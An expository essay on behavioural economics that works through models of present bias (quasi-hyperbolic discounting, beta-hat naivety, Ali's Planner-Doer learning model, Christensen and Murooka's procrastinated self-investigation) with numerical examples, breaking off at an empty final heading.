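# Whether people learn their own present bias through repeated experience

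## Present bias, beliefs about it, and what counts as learning

Present bias is the tendency to give a cost or benefit more weight when it falls now than it would get at any later date. A present-biased person sincerely plans on Friday to start exercising on Monday, but on Monday would rather start on Tuesday. Economists use the idea to explain procrastination, undersaving, overeating and failed attempts to quit smoking. People's beliefs about their own present bias are a separate matter. Many seem to expect to be more patient next week than they are today, but when next week comes they are not.

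Each failed plan is evidence against that expectation, but economists disagree about whether people give it up. Some think experience teaches people about themselves. Others argue that people put off finding out, forget their failures, or remember them but blame something else. Telling these accounts apart requires an exact statement of what a person believes, which the standard model of present bias expresses as a number.

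### The model

Write uₜ for how good or bad day t is for a person, counted on that day alone. On day t she ranks the futures open to her by

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The weights on today, tomorrow and the days after are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The number δ, which is at most 1, represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks the weight by the same proportion for each extra day of delay. The number β represents present bias and is below 1 for a present-biased person. It multiplies the weight on every future day once, however distant that day is. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to a single person's self-control in the 1990s.

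Ordinary impatience cannot replace β. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) show in *Present Bias* that someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow, and discounts every day at that same rate, would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. Nobody cares forty times more about now than about next year. Discounting at a constant rate also never makes a person change her mind as time passes, whereas β does. Laibson (2018) shows this in a lecture by setting δ = 1 and β = 1/2. On Monday, she gives Tuesday and Wednesday a weight of one half each, so she treats them alike. On Tuesday, she gives that day a weight of 1 and Wednesday still one half, so she now cares twice as much about Tuesday.

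A gym session, for example, might cause 6 units of discomfort on the day and bring 8 units of well-being the day after, with δ = 1 and β = 0.7. (Present bias applies to when people feel things, which may not be when money changes hands.) A few days ahead, both effects are in the future, so β multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. The session is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and she plans to go. On the day itself, the discomfort is immediate, so β reduces only the benefit. The session is now worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = 5.6 − 6 = −0.4, and she stays at home.

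What she forecasts beforehand depends on a further number, β̂ (say "beta-hat"), the value of β that she expects to act on in future. Someone with β̂ = β is sophisticated: she knows her own present bias. Someone with β̂ above β is naive, fully so if β̂ = 1 and partially if β̂ lies between β and 1. Three people with the same β of 0.7 can hold these beliefs about the same session:

| Believed present bias (β̂) | Expected worth on the day | Forecast | What she does |
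|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully naive) | 8 − 6 = 2 | goes | stays at home |
| 0.8 (partially naive) | 6.4 − 6 = 0.4 | goes | stays at home |
| 0.7 (sophisticated) | 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 | stays at home | stays at home |

The forecast changes from going to staying at home when β̂ falls below 0.75. A woman with β̂ = 0.74 is still slightly naive, but she correctly expects to stay at home, so asking about this session alone would not distinguish her from the sophisticated woman. The partially naive woman in the table knows that she has a self-control problem, but this knowledge is of no practical use here because she makes the same wrong forecast as the woman who thinks she has none.

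### From Strotz's conjecture to a fixed belief

Learning has been part of the formal study of broken plans from the start. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked when a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it if nothing unexpected happens. He found that she will do so only if she discounts the future at a constant rate. Anyone else keeps overturning her own plans, but Strotz wrote that such a person "may learn to distrust his future behaviour". She can then bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually keep. Strotz drew his evidence from everyday life, citing Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

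That sentence, with its "may," is a conjecture. Strotz did not describe how the learning happens or how long it takes. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train them out of it. He thought this training sometimes changes their tastes permanently and sometimes only teaches them to act consistently, in which case their impatience still shows in splurges and binges. He also thought some people, whom he called spendthrifts, never learn because they lack training or insight.

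Later economists mostly assumed that people foresee their present bias either perfectly or not at all. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two assumptions in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In their best-known example, a person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. Her β is 1/2, so she gives future films half weight. If she is fully naive, she compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, so she goes to the cinema and expects to write next Saturday. The next Saturday she compares 5 with 4, and the week after 8 with 6.5, so she keeps putting the report off. She writes it on the last Saturday and misses the best film. A sophisticated person with the same β writes on the second Saturday, because she foresees that otherwise she will not write until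 the fourth.

On each of the first two Saturdays the naive person expected to write the following week, and both times she was wrong. Her third forecast came true only because the deadline left her no choice. Without a deadline, she can be wrong any number of times. Suppose a chore takes an effort of 6 once and then brings a benefit of 1 every day for years, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 as before. If she does it today instead of tomorrow, the effort counts for 6 instead of 4.2, a difference of 1.8, and she gains one extra day's benefit, which counts for only 0.7. So she waits. If she is fully naive, she is sure she will do it tomorrow, because she expects the extra weight on immediate effort to be gone by then. But tomorrow she faces the same comparison and waits again. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard it as realistic that people predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow.

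In *Choice and Procrastination* (2000, final version 2001), O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced β̂ to cover cases between the two extremes. They proved that a person with any naivety, however slight, will procrastinate severely in some settings. The proof requires β̂ to stay fixed. The person in their model is certain of her β̂, expects always to hold the same belief, and does not revise it whatever she sees herself do. In a footnote, they call it central to the analysis that she never fully learns her true self-control problem, or that if she does, she continues to underestimate it case by case.

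*Learning Self-Control* (Ali 2011) points out that a partially naive person may see her own behaviour contradict her beliefs in every period, and that leaving those beliefs unrevised in effect assumes she gets no feedback about her payoffs or her past. The rest of the literature tries to solve this puzzle. Part of the problem is that she is certain of her beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, cannot change a belief held with probability 1, and it gives no answer when an event she gave probability zero occurs. If she had put even a small probability on β = 0.7, she could revise her beliefs after her first missed session.

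O'Donoghue and Rabin gave a psychological reason for assuming that naive people stay naive. In their 1999 paper, they grant that there is something to the idea that such people will eventually notice their own procrastination. But they suspect that people have a powerful ability not to apply general lessons to particular cases. Someone can know that their projects always run late and still be too optimistic about the current one. This fits common experience with deadlines, but they offer it in a footnote and do not test it.

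### What experience could change

"Learning from experience" about one's self-control can mean at least four different things, and the gym-goer could show any of them.

Her forecast of her behaviour may change. After missing enough Monday sessions, she stops expecting to go, without having any theory of why she misses them. That forecast may be accurate for Monday sessions but not help her predict how she will handle diets or tax returns.

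Her belief β̂ may change. If she knows for certain that a session takes effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 8, one missed session rules out every β above 0.75. Sessions that vary in difficulty would narrow the range further. If she goes when the effort is 5.5 and stays at home when it is 5.7, her β lies between about 0.69 and 0.71. A corrected β̂ should be useful well beyond the gym, because the same number enters every choice between now and later, but it is less clear how far the correction carries over in practice. Ali thinks awareness probably differs from one setting to another, so someone might know all about her tendency to procrastinate and still misjudge how easily she could become addicted to a drug.

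If she is unsure of the cost, one missed session is no longer decisive, because she may change her beliefs about the activity rather than about her present bias. A woman with β̂ = 0.8 who stays at home can keep that belief about herself if she decides that the session really costs 6.5, since 6.4 − 6.5 is below zero. She has then attributed the effect of her present bias to the unpleasantness of exercise, a mistake known as misattribution. She will now forecast correctly that she stays at home while being as wrong about β as before, a combination called apparent sophistication. Her revised estimate of the cost may also be right, since beginners do misjudge how hard or how pleasant an activity will be. Ali shows by example that having to learn about temptation and payoffs at the same time slows learning.

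Finally, β may change, or a habit may form. If training of the kind Strotz had in mind raised the partially naive woman's β to 0.8, the session would be worth 0.4 on the day and she would go. Her old forecast would then come true without her having learned anything about herself. A habit that lowered the cost to 5.5 would have the same effect at the old β, since 5.6 − 5.5 is positive. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin list habit formation and projection bias (mispredicting one's own future tastes) among the things that researchers have confused with present bias or with evidence against it.

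Strictly speaking, people learn about their present bias only when β̂ moves towards β. Better forecasts are weaker evidence of this learning than they look, because each of the other changes can also improve forecasts.

The difference matters to a value learner, a system that infers what a person values from her choices and statements. She could miss an exercise session because she dislikes exercise or because her β is 0.7, and her forecast of whether she would go helps to distinguish the two. If her β̂ shifts with experience, the same forecast, or the same refusal to bind herself, can't be interpreted the same way in her tenth month as in her first. A system that treats β̂ as fixed will wrongly infer that her values have changed when her self-knowledge has.

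### Three ways to measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe β̂ directly, so they infer it from what people predict they will do, what people will pay for an incentive, or whether people choose to restrict their own future options.

The most direct measure is the prediction gap, the difference between what people forecast they will do and what they do. It works best when the choice is a quantity. Suppose a dull job consists of separate tasks. The first takes 1 unit of effort, the second 2, and so on, and each earns a payment worth 10 of the same units, paid next week. Choosing in advance, a person with β = 0.7 wants to do ten tasks. On the day, each payment feels like 7, so she stops after seven. If her β̂ is 0.8, she will have forecast eight. The difference between ten and seven reflects her present bias, and the difference between eight and seven is the prediction gap. A researcher can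 calculate both β and β̂ from these numbers, which a yes-or-no question about a gym session would not allow.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, used a design of this kind. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do, immediately or on later dates, at various wages, and also predicted their own later choices. They took on 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated β of 0.83, and their predictions showed little sign that they expected this difference.

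To infer β̂ from a prediction gap, a researcher has to assume that people report what they expect, not what they hope or intend. The researcher must also assume that people know how tiresome the work is and are not systematically wrong about how busy or tired they will be, because a perfectly sophisticated person who always overestimates her free time will still miss her forecasts. Paying people for accurate forecasts encourages honest answers, but it also gives them a reason to do the amount of work they predicted, and a large enough payment turns the forecast into a commitment.

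The behaviour change premium is the amount people will pay for an incentive beyond the money they expect to earn from it, so it does not rely on a forecast alone. If the gym-goer is offered a reward of 1 for attending, paid the day after, the session is worth 0.7 × 9 − 6 = 0.3 to her on the day, and she goes. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would stay at home without the reward, so she values the offer in advance at 3, which is the reward of 1 plus the 2 she gains from a session she would otherwise have missed. Her premium is 2. The two naive women expect to go anyway, so they value the offer at 1, the amount they expect to collect, and their premium is zero. A person with no self-control problem would never pay more than her expected earnings, because any change the incentive made to her behaviour would be one she had not wanted for its own sake.

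A positive premium suggests that people think they have a self-control problem. To tell whether they are right, the researcher still needs to estimate β from their actual behaviour. The method also assumes that people treat small, uncertain sums as worth roughly their expected value, and that they like the incentive for its effect on their behaviour, not because accepting it feels virtuous or because the experimenter seems to want them to.

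Demand for commitment is the oldest of the three measures. A commitment is a choice made in advance that removes or penalises later options. O'Donoghue and Rabin argued in 1999 that only people with some sophistication would want one, because a fully naive person trusts her future self and sees no point in restricting it. The sophisticated gym-goer would pay up to 2 for a fine that was sure to get her to the gym, while the woman with β̂ = 1 would pay nothing.

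Such choices show awareness only if people have no other reason to accept the restriction and no good reason to refuse it. Both conditions often fail, and later experiments have found that demand for commitment is a poor measure of awareness. Illiquid savings accounts usually pay more interest, so a naive saver who never expects to need the money will also choose one. Shoppers who buy snacks in small packets may be rationing themselves, or they may repeatedly and wrongly predict that they will not want many. A fully sophisticated person may also refuse commitment because future tastes and opportunities are uncertain, which Strotz thought was the reason commitment was not more common.

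Partially naive people may commit but choose too weak a commitment. For example, the woman with β̂ = 0.74 expects the session to be worth −0.08 on the day, so she signs up for an immediate fine of 0.1 for staying at home, believing it will be enough to make her go. On the day, the session is worth −0.4, which is worse than the fine, so she stays at home and pays.

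## The view that experience corrects naivety

If a person is at all unsure about her self-control and revises her beliefs sensibly, her broken plans should eventually teach her how present-biased she is. This argument restates Strotz's conjecture in terms of evidence, and Ali worked out when it holds. He found that overconfidence eventually disappears if it leaves people free to fail, but excessive pessimism can persist indefinitely because people who distrust themselves stop giving themselves the chance to do well.

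### The Planner and the Doer

Ali divides a person into two parts, a Planner and a Doer. The Planner looks far ahead, discounts at a constant rate and decides how much freedom to give the Doer. The Doer makes the choice on the day and gives too much weight to the present. The Doer has a fixed type, θ, between 0 and 1, where a low θ means weak self-control. The Planner does not know θ.

In the simplest version, an activity such as exercise brings a benefit b at a cost s that varies from period to period. At the start of each period, before he knows s, the Planner either commits to the activity, whatever s turns out to be, or stays flexible and lets the Doer decide once s is known. The Planner wants the activity to happen whenever b is greater than s, but the Doer acts only when θb is greater than s. If the benefit comes later than the cost, θ therefore discounts it as β would. The Planner's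 probabilities for the possible values of θ replace the single number β̂.

Commitment forces the person to act even on days when acting isn't worthwhile. Flexibility lets him skip those days, but the Doer will also skip some days when it is worthwhile.

After each free choice, the Planner sees whether the Doer acted and updates his belief by Bayes' rule. He learns nothing when he commits, because a strong Doer and a weak one then do the same thing. Ali gives the example of a diner who should usually eat fish but is tempted by steak. If he always books a table at a restaurant that serves only fish, he never finds out whether he could have resisted steak elsewhere.

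### How one lapse can end the learning

Suppose the benefit is 0.75 and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The Doer is either weak (θ = 0.4) or strong (θ = 0.9).

| | Weak Doer (θ = 0.4) | Strong Doer (θ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting when free (θb) | 0.3 | 0.675 |
| Average value of a free period | 0.18 | 0.278 |
| Average value of a committed period | 0.25 | 0.25 |

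A committed period is worth the benefit minus the average cost, or 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A free period is worth the probability that the Doer acts, multiplied by the difference between the benefit and the average cost on the days when it acts. For the weak Doer this is 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.18, so a Planner who knew his Doer was weak would commit. A Planner who knew his Doer was strong would stay flexible.

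This Planner starts out 80 per cent sure that his Doer is strong. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume he cares only about the current period. He then prefers flexibility to commitment as long as he is more than about 71 per cent sure that the Doer is strong, so he begins by staying flexible.

Now the Doer lapses. A strong Doer does this with probability 0.325 and a weak one with probability 0.7, so the new belief is

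(0.8 × 0.325) / (0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65

This belief is below 0.71, so the Planner commits. A second lapse would have lowered it to 0.46, but once he commits, he sees no more lapses or successes. His belief therefore stays the same, and he commits in every later period.

If the Doer was strong, committing permanently is a mistake, and the Planner loses 0.028 every period from then on. A strong Doer lapses in the first period with probability 0.325, and some get through the first period but have an unlucky run later. Across all possible histories, about 47 per cent of Planners with a strong Doer end up permanently committed.

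A Planner who cares about the future is harder to discourage, because a period without commitment also gives him information about the Doer. At a belief of 0.65, trying once more leaves him 0.006 worse off in that period than committing. But there is a 54 per cent chance that the Doer will act, which would raise the Planner's belief to 0.81 and make flexibility worth 0.009 more than commitment in each later period. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, all later periods combined count nine times as much as the present one. The expected future gain is therefore about 0.046, which is larger than the immediate loss, so he should try again.

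Patience makes the trap less likely but does not remove it. Even if a single free period were certain to reveal the Doer's type, a Planner with δ = 0.9 would commit once his belief that the Doer is strong fell below about 0.2. Four lapses in a row lower that belief from 0.8 to 0.16, and a strong Doer has roughly a one in ninety chance of starting with four lapses. Ali proves that the Planner's losses disappear only in the limit as δ approaches 1. He also points out that a patient Planner tolerates many lapses in order to learn, so for a while researchers cannot distinguish him from a naive one.

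### Why optimism is corrected and pessimism can last

With a weak Doer, the same Planner eventually makes the right choice, which is to commit. While he trusts the Doer enough to leave it free, it lapses 70 per cent of the time, and these lapses lower his trust. In the example, he commits after about two and a half periods on average.

Ali proves that this happens with probability 1. Each free period multiplies the odds that the Doer is strong by 2.25 if the Doer acts and by 0.46 if it lapses, so the belief cannot settle at a middling value while the Doer is free. But a belief that follows Bayes' rule must eventually settle, so it either approaches certainty or drops below the point where the Planner commits. Bayes' rule does not lead to certainty in something false if the truth had some probability at the start. A Planner with a weak Doer must therefore end up committing, while a Planner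 with a strong Doer may either learn the truth or get stuck committing.

The result is about choices more than beliefs. The Planner who has a weak Doer and commits after one lapse does what a sophisticated person would do, but he still thinks his Doer is probably strong. Asked how often he would exercise if left to himself, he would honestly say 54 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Because he never again acts without a commitment, his β̂ moves a little towards β and then stops, and his prediction gap can last for ever. Ali therefore distinguishes adequate learning, in which the Planner does as well as if he knew θ, from complete learning, in which he does know it.

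*It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) describes a similar asymmetry in how people learn about their own ability. In its model, success depends on a person's ability and on her surroundings, such as her job, and she is unsure of both. Someone who overrates herself blames a poor result on her job and moves to another. After disappointing results in several jobs, she can no longer blame the job. Someone who underrates herself does better than she expected, credits the job and stays, so she may never find out how able she is.

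Neither model shows that optimism always corrects itself faster than pessimism. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that sensible updating can leave people persistently overconfident or underconfident when effort and ability reinforce each other. Which of these occurs depends especially on how effort affects the variance of results. For example, if working harder makes results much more erratic, a confident person who works hard may get poorer evidence about herself than a timid person does. The evidence in Ali's example is simpler, because the Doer's choices are informative only when they are free. The asymmetry in his result comes from this feature and need not hold where both confident and timid people keep getting evidence.

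There is little direct evidence that people fall into the pessimism trap with their own self-control. Demand for commitment is not evidence of it, since a person who commits fully may be right to do so. Ali suggests testing for the trap by subsidising a less familiar kind of commitment for a while and then withdrawing the subsidy. If people's choices change permanently, they had not learned enough about themselves before. He cites a trial in which reimbursing smokers for treatment raised the rate of quitting, and notes that temporary subsidies for drug rehabilitation often seem to have lasting effects. But addiction is a poor setting for this test because people who quit for a few months also become less dependent, and that alone could explain why they don't relapse.

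In *Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap*, Tyack, Arouna and colleagues studied 1,957 farmers in West Africa and found that the farmers' confidence bias strongly predicted how willing they were to experiment with drought-resistant crop varieties. This supports the argument's claim that people's beliefs about themselves affect how much they experiment. It does not show that those beliefs stay wrong for years, and misjudging one's skill with a new crop is different from misjudging one's self-control.

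### How partial commitment restores learning

The Planner in the example gets stuck because he has to choose between complete freedom and none. Real commitments often push people towards acting but leave them able to refuse. For example, people promise a friend that they will go running, or use websites such as stickK.com to sign contracts that penalise them if they fail.

Ali adds a bond to the example. The Planner pays a deposit in advance and gets a refund only if the Doer acts. For a weak Doer, the ideal refund is 0.45, with a deposit of 0.3375. With the refund, the Doer acts whenever the cost is below 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, which is exactly when the Planner wants it to. The Doer acts three times in four, so the refunds equal the deposits on average, and the period is worth 0.281, compared with 0.25 under full commitment.

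If the Doer is strong, the same bond always makes it act, because 0.675 + 0.45 is more than 1, the highest possible cost. The Planner then gets what full commitment would give him and also profits from the deposit. A bond is therefore at least as good as full commitment whichever type of Doer he has, so he never needs to take away the Doer's freedom entirely.

The Planner also keeps learning under this bond, because a strong Doer never lapses while a weak one lapses a quarter of the time. A single lapse would prove that the Doer is weak. Ten periods without one would raise the Planner's belief that the Doer is strong from 0.65 to 0.97, and he could then switch to a much smaller bond.

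Ali's general condition for learning to succeed is called full commitment distinguishability. It applies to any number of types and to commitments that either restrict the Doer's options or change its incentives. Three definitions are needed:

- â is the action the Planner would choose if he had to fix one action for all circumstances.
- Θ̂ is the set of types for which fixing â is the best the Planner can do even when he knows the type.
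- Ĉ(θ) is the set of commitments under which a Doer of type θ always chooses â.

The condition is that, for almost every type θ̂ in Θ̂ and every type θ outside it,

Ĉ(θ̂) ⊈ Ĉ(θ)

The condition requires that, given a type that should have no freedom and one that should have some, there is a commitment that binds the first but leaves the second some choice. The original example fails this condition because the only commitment that binds the weak Doer also binds the strong one. If bonds are available, a fully informed Planner would never remove all freedom, so Θ̂ is empty and the condition holds automatically.

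When the condition holds, Ali proves that learning is adequate however impatient the Planner is, as long as his starting belief gives every type some probability. The Planner can restrain the types that need it while leaving the others a little freedom, so he can learn without sacrificing anything today. If the Doer uses that freedom, the Planner can infer its type from the frequency of its choices. If it never does, he can rule out the types that would have used it. When the condition fails, even a fairly patient Planner may not learn adequately from some starting beliefs.

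Adding an option can make the condition fail. In one of Ali's examples, the benefit is again 0.75, θ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the only useful incentive is a reward of 0.75 for acting. This reward makes every type above 1/3 act all the time. Those types have no better option, and the condition holds. Adding a smaller reward of 3/16 gives types above 5/12 a better option because it lets them skip the most costly days. The Planner should now give these types some freedom, but every commitment that removes the freedom of a type between 1/3 and 5/12 also removes the freedom of types above 5/12. A Planner who thinks his θ is probably 0.4 may keep using the large reward and never discover that the small one would have been enough.

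### Why savers end up sophisticated

Economists have assumed sophistication most often when studying saving, and critics such as Ariel Rubinstein have called the assumption unrealistic. Ali's model offers a defence, because savers do not need perfect foresight at the start if experience eventually leads them to the choices they would have made with it.

Each year, the Planner locks part of his wealth into an illiquid asset, such as a retirement account, and the Doer spends as much of the rest as it likes. The person's needs vary from year to year, so locking away too much also does harm. The Planner observes what the Doer spends but does not have to know how pressing the needs were.

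If he had to save the same fraction of wealth every year, the best fraction would be

ŝ = δ^(1/σ) R^((1−σ)/σ)

where R is one plus the rate of return and σ measures how much he dislikes uneven spending. With σ = 1 the formula reduces to ŝ = δ. For δ = 0.95, he would save 95 per cent of his wealth each year and spend 5 per cent.

A Planner who locks up 95 per cent, the most he could ever want to, can still learn whether his Doer needs so strict a lock. A Doer who would spend at least 5 per cent even in the years of least need spends exactly 5 per cent every year, and a fixed rate is the best policy for him. A Doer with more self-control spends less than 5 per cent in some years, and when the Planner sees money left over, he knows that he can loosen the lock. The condition therefore holds, and the Planner ends up locking away the same fraction as a sophisticated person would.

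The theorem describes what happens eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. A person who makes one major savings decision a year makes perhaps forty in a working life. Ali acknowledges that mistakes made while learning can leave someone poorer than they would have been with full knowledge. The result therefore supports assuming sophistication more strongly for frequent, long-running decisions than for choices people make a few times, such as when to retire.

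### What the argument requires

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, take Ali's theorem to mean that experience should correct optimism about self-control. If so, his model can't explain naivety that survives long experience. They consider two possible explanations: people may blame their failures on something other than poor self-control, or they may remember their past behaviour badly.

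Both candidates correspond to assumptions in the model. To learn, the Planner has to remember how often the Doer gave in. Under Ali's condition, he can learn without knowing the circumstances of each choice, though probably more slowly.

The Planner must also have given the truth some chance from the start, unlike the naive people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. In models where people start by ruling out the truth, they can remain too optimistic or too pessimistic about themselves. Ali notes that even where partial commitments would allow learning, a Planner who rules out the truth could restrict his choices forever and never see evidence against his belief.

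In Ali's model, updating is automatic and effortless. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, stress that Ali's result depends on this and on a flexible commitment device. In their own model, people have to choose to learn and may put it off. Ali's Planner, the part of the person that handles the evidence, would not put it off because he has no present bias. Ali built the model this way partly for tractability, because the standard model of present bias can have many solutions and gives people a reason to behave well to impress their future selves.

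The Planner also knows exactly how the activity's costs vary and what it is worth. Ali shows that learning can fail without this knowledge. Suppose the activity is either ordinary, with costs between 0 and 1 as before, or hard, with every cost higher by 0.375. A weak Doer acts 30 per cent of the time when the activity is ordinary. A strong Doer acts when the cost is below 0.675, which also happens 30 per cent of the time when the activity is hard. If the Planner never learns what the costs were, he cannot tell these two cases apart, however long he watches.

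The mistake matters because the two explanations call for different responses. A weak Doer facing an ordinary activity needs commitment. A strong Doer facing a hard activity is better left free, because commitment is then worth 0.75 − 0.875, or −0.125 a period.

Suppose the Doer is weak and the activity ordinary. The Planner, who again ignores the future, starts with a belief of 0.8 that the Doer is strong and 0.2 that the activity is hard. After long experience, he considers two explanations equally likely, a strong Doer with a hard activity and a weak Doer with an ordinary one, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. By the exact condition in Ali's appendix, he stays flexible as long as he gives the first explanation a probability above 0.27, so he never commits and loses 0.07 a period for ever. Given his high opinion of the Doer, an initial belief of just over one in twelve that the activity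 is hard would have been enough to keep him from committing. He makes no error in using Bayes' rule and comes to forecast correctly that he will act 30 per cent of the time, so he appears sophisticated, but he goes on overestimating θ.

The breakdown is permanent only because the Planner gets no information about costs. With any informative feedback he will eventually tell the explanations apart and commit, although this may take a long time if the feedback is slow. Exercise does not fit the extreme case well because people feel the effort at once, but its benefits are harder to observe, which raises the same difficulty. The Doer's choices depend on the product θb, so a θ of 0.4 with a benefit of 0.75 leads to the same behaviour as a θ of 0.8 with a benefit of 0.375. People may wait decades to find out what exercise or a pension has done for them. Until then, they cannot tell from their own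 behaviour whether they lack self-control or the activity is worth less than they had thought.

Varied experience can help correct naivety. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that someone who stays in one environment may never distinguish the effect of her own ability from that of the environment, however many results she sees, but that moving between environments lets her find what her results have in common. By the same reasoning, someone who gives up on the gym, then running, then swimming has better evidence about herself than someone who has missed a hundred sessions at one gym.

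Ali uses slow learning to reconcile his theorem with field studies that appear to show naivety. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that many people with monthly gym contracts went so rarely that they would have saved money by paying for each visit. They also cancelled late, which DellaVigna and Malmendier took as a sign of partial naivety. Ali replies that these were first-time customers, who were probably still learning about both their self-control and what the gym offered. Keeping the contract a little longer could be worth the money for what they would learn. This is a fair point about new members, but it becomes less convincing the longer someone pays without going.

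## The view that people put off learning about themselves

Christensen and Murooka, unlike Ali, treat learning as a chore. In their model, a person learns about her self-control only if she sets aside time to work out what her past behavior implies, and she may put this off forever.

### Why she never gets round to it

The person is either time-consistent, meaning that her plans do not change as time passes, or time-inconsistent, and her type never changes. She is unsure which type she will be in future and gives probability q to being time-consistent, so q takes the place of β̂ here. A time-inconsistent person with q = 0.9 is naive, but she is not certain that she will be time-consistent.

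Each week she investigates herself, works on a task, or does neither. Investigating reveals her type perfectly, and she never forgets it. Until she investigates, she keeps believing q, whatever she sees herself do. She cannot commit in advance to what she will do later. In the simplest version, she must investigate before she can start the task. For example, someone choosing a savings plan may first need to know whether she could leave the money alone.

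In Christensen and Murooka's example, the task takes an effort of 1 and brings a benefit of just over 1.5 a week later. Investigating takes a week but no effort. The time-inconsistent woman discounts hyperbolically, giving an event t weeks away a weight of 1/(1 + t/2).

| When she does the task | Weight on the effort | Weight on the benefit | Worth to her today |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week | 1 | 2/3 | just above 0 |
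| Next week | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
| In two weeks | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0.100 |

She would rather do the task at any of these times than never, but today she most wants to do it in two weeks. Moving the task from next week to the week after makes the effort feel lighter by 0.167 and reduces the benefit by only 0.15.

If there is a deadline, her choices follow by working backwards from it:

- In the last week, she does the task if she has already investigated. Otherwise it is too late.
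- One week earlier, she investigates if she has not yet done so, because this is her last chance.
- Two weeks before the deadline, she waits. If she investigated and proved to be time-consistent, she would do the task next week, which is worth 0.083. By waiting, she makes sure of doing it in the last week, which is worth 0.100.
- In every earlier week she also waits. With q = 0.9, investigating is worth at most 0.9 × 0.083 + 0.1 × 0.100 = 0.085. Waiting is worth at least 0.9 × 0.100 = 0.090, because she thinks she will probably investigate next week and do the task the week after.

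She therefore investigates at the last possible moment and finishes on time. Christensen and Murooka show that any q above 6/7 produces this delay. Their bound is conservative because it gives waiting no value if she turns out to be time-inconsistent. Under the exact condition in their appendix, any q above zero produces the delay if the benefit is close enough to 1.5, although she foresees most of it when q is low.

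Without a deadline, she may never finish. If she investigates this week, she will know that letting next week pass would mean a very long wait, so she will do the task next week. That is worth 0.083. If she does not investigate, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she will investigate next week and do the task the week after, which is worth 0.090. So she waits, and a week later she faces the same comparison. Her real chance of investigating next week is zero. But she always gave a 10 per cent chance to being someone who never investigates, so, unlike the naive person in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, she never sees herself do something she had thought impossible.

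### How much depends on the form of impatience

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, a person has no reason to put off free learning, because β discounts next week and the week after equally. Investigating takes a week, so she cannot do the task today in any case, and delaying the investigation would only move the task from next week to the week after. That move leaves the task's value to her today unchanged if δ = 1 and lowers it if δ is below 1. Christensen and Murooka say that their result, in which people put off even free learning, requires a conflict among her future selves, not only between her present self and the later ones. She must prefer, today, to do the task in two weeks rather than one. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this preference because impatience keeps declining after the first week.

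The postponement returns if investigating takes even a small effort. Suppose β = 0.7, δ is very close to 1, and the task takes an effort of 6 and brings a benefit of 9 a day later. Doing the task tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (9 − 6) = 2.1 today. If investigating takes an effort of m, doing it now is worth 2.1 − m. With q = 0.9, leaving it until tomorrow seems to be worth 0.9 × (2.1 − 0.7m), which is more whenever m is above about 0.57. That is less than a tenth of the effort the task itself takes, and with q = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 0.07. An evening with one's bank statements, or the discomfort of admitting a weakness, could easily be that burdensome. So anyone who prefers the standard model can still accept the argument that people postpone learning about themselves, but not the claim that they do so even when it takes no effort.

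### Neglected alternatives and misdirected learning

A person may also put off choosing what to do. Christensen and Murooka describe someone who would go to university if she knew she was time-consistent and start an apprenticeship if she knew she was not. She thinks university is probably right for her but would rather begin next year. The apprenticeship looks like a poor choice because she thinks she will probably get a degree, so she never starts either one. In a 2020 revision, they use the model to explain why people pursue implausible dreams and never start on anything.

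This works only if the neglected alternative is worth little. With the same hyperbolic weights, free learning and q = 0.9, suppose that university takes an effort of 1 and brings a benefit of 1.4. By Christensen and Murooka's condition, she keeps waiting if an effortless apprenticeship would bring her less than 0.12, but not if it would bring more. University would be worth 0.4 to a time-consistent person, more than three times that threshold.

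People are usually unsure of their ability too, and Christensen and Murooka argue that this can lead them to investigate the wrong thing. In their model, a person can find out her ability without effort before she can investigate her self-control. The task is not worth doing if her ability is low, so finding out seems useful, and she does. If her ability turns out to be high, she then postpones investigating her self-control and never does the task. They argue that if she had not learned her ability, she would have investigated her self-control at once and finished the task. They call this misdirected learning.

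However, the assumptions behind this result contradict each other. The result requires her to prefer doing the task in one week to doing it in two when she expects an average benefit, but to prefer the longer wait when she knows that the benefit is high. Waiting delays the benefit, so a larger benefit makes waiting less attractive. With the weights in the table, she prefers the longer wait only if the benefit is below 5/3 of the effort. If the average benefit is above that level, the high one is too. A weaker version of the argument holds, in which she may investigate her ability promptly and leave learning about her self-control for later. But she would have put that off anyway, so learning about her ability does her no harm.

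### Ignorance that helps

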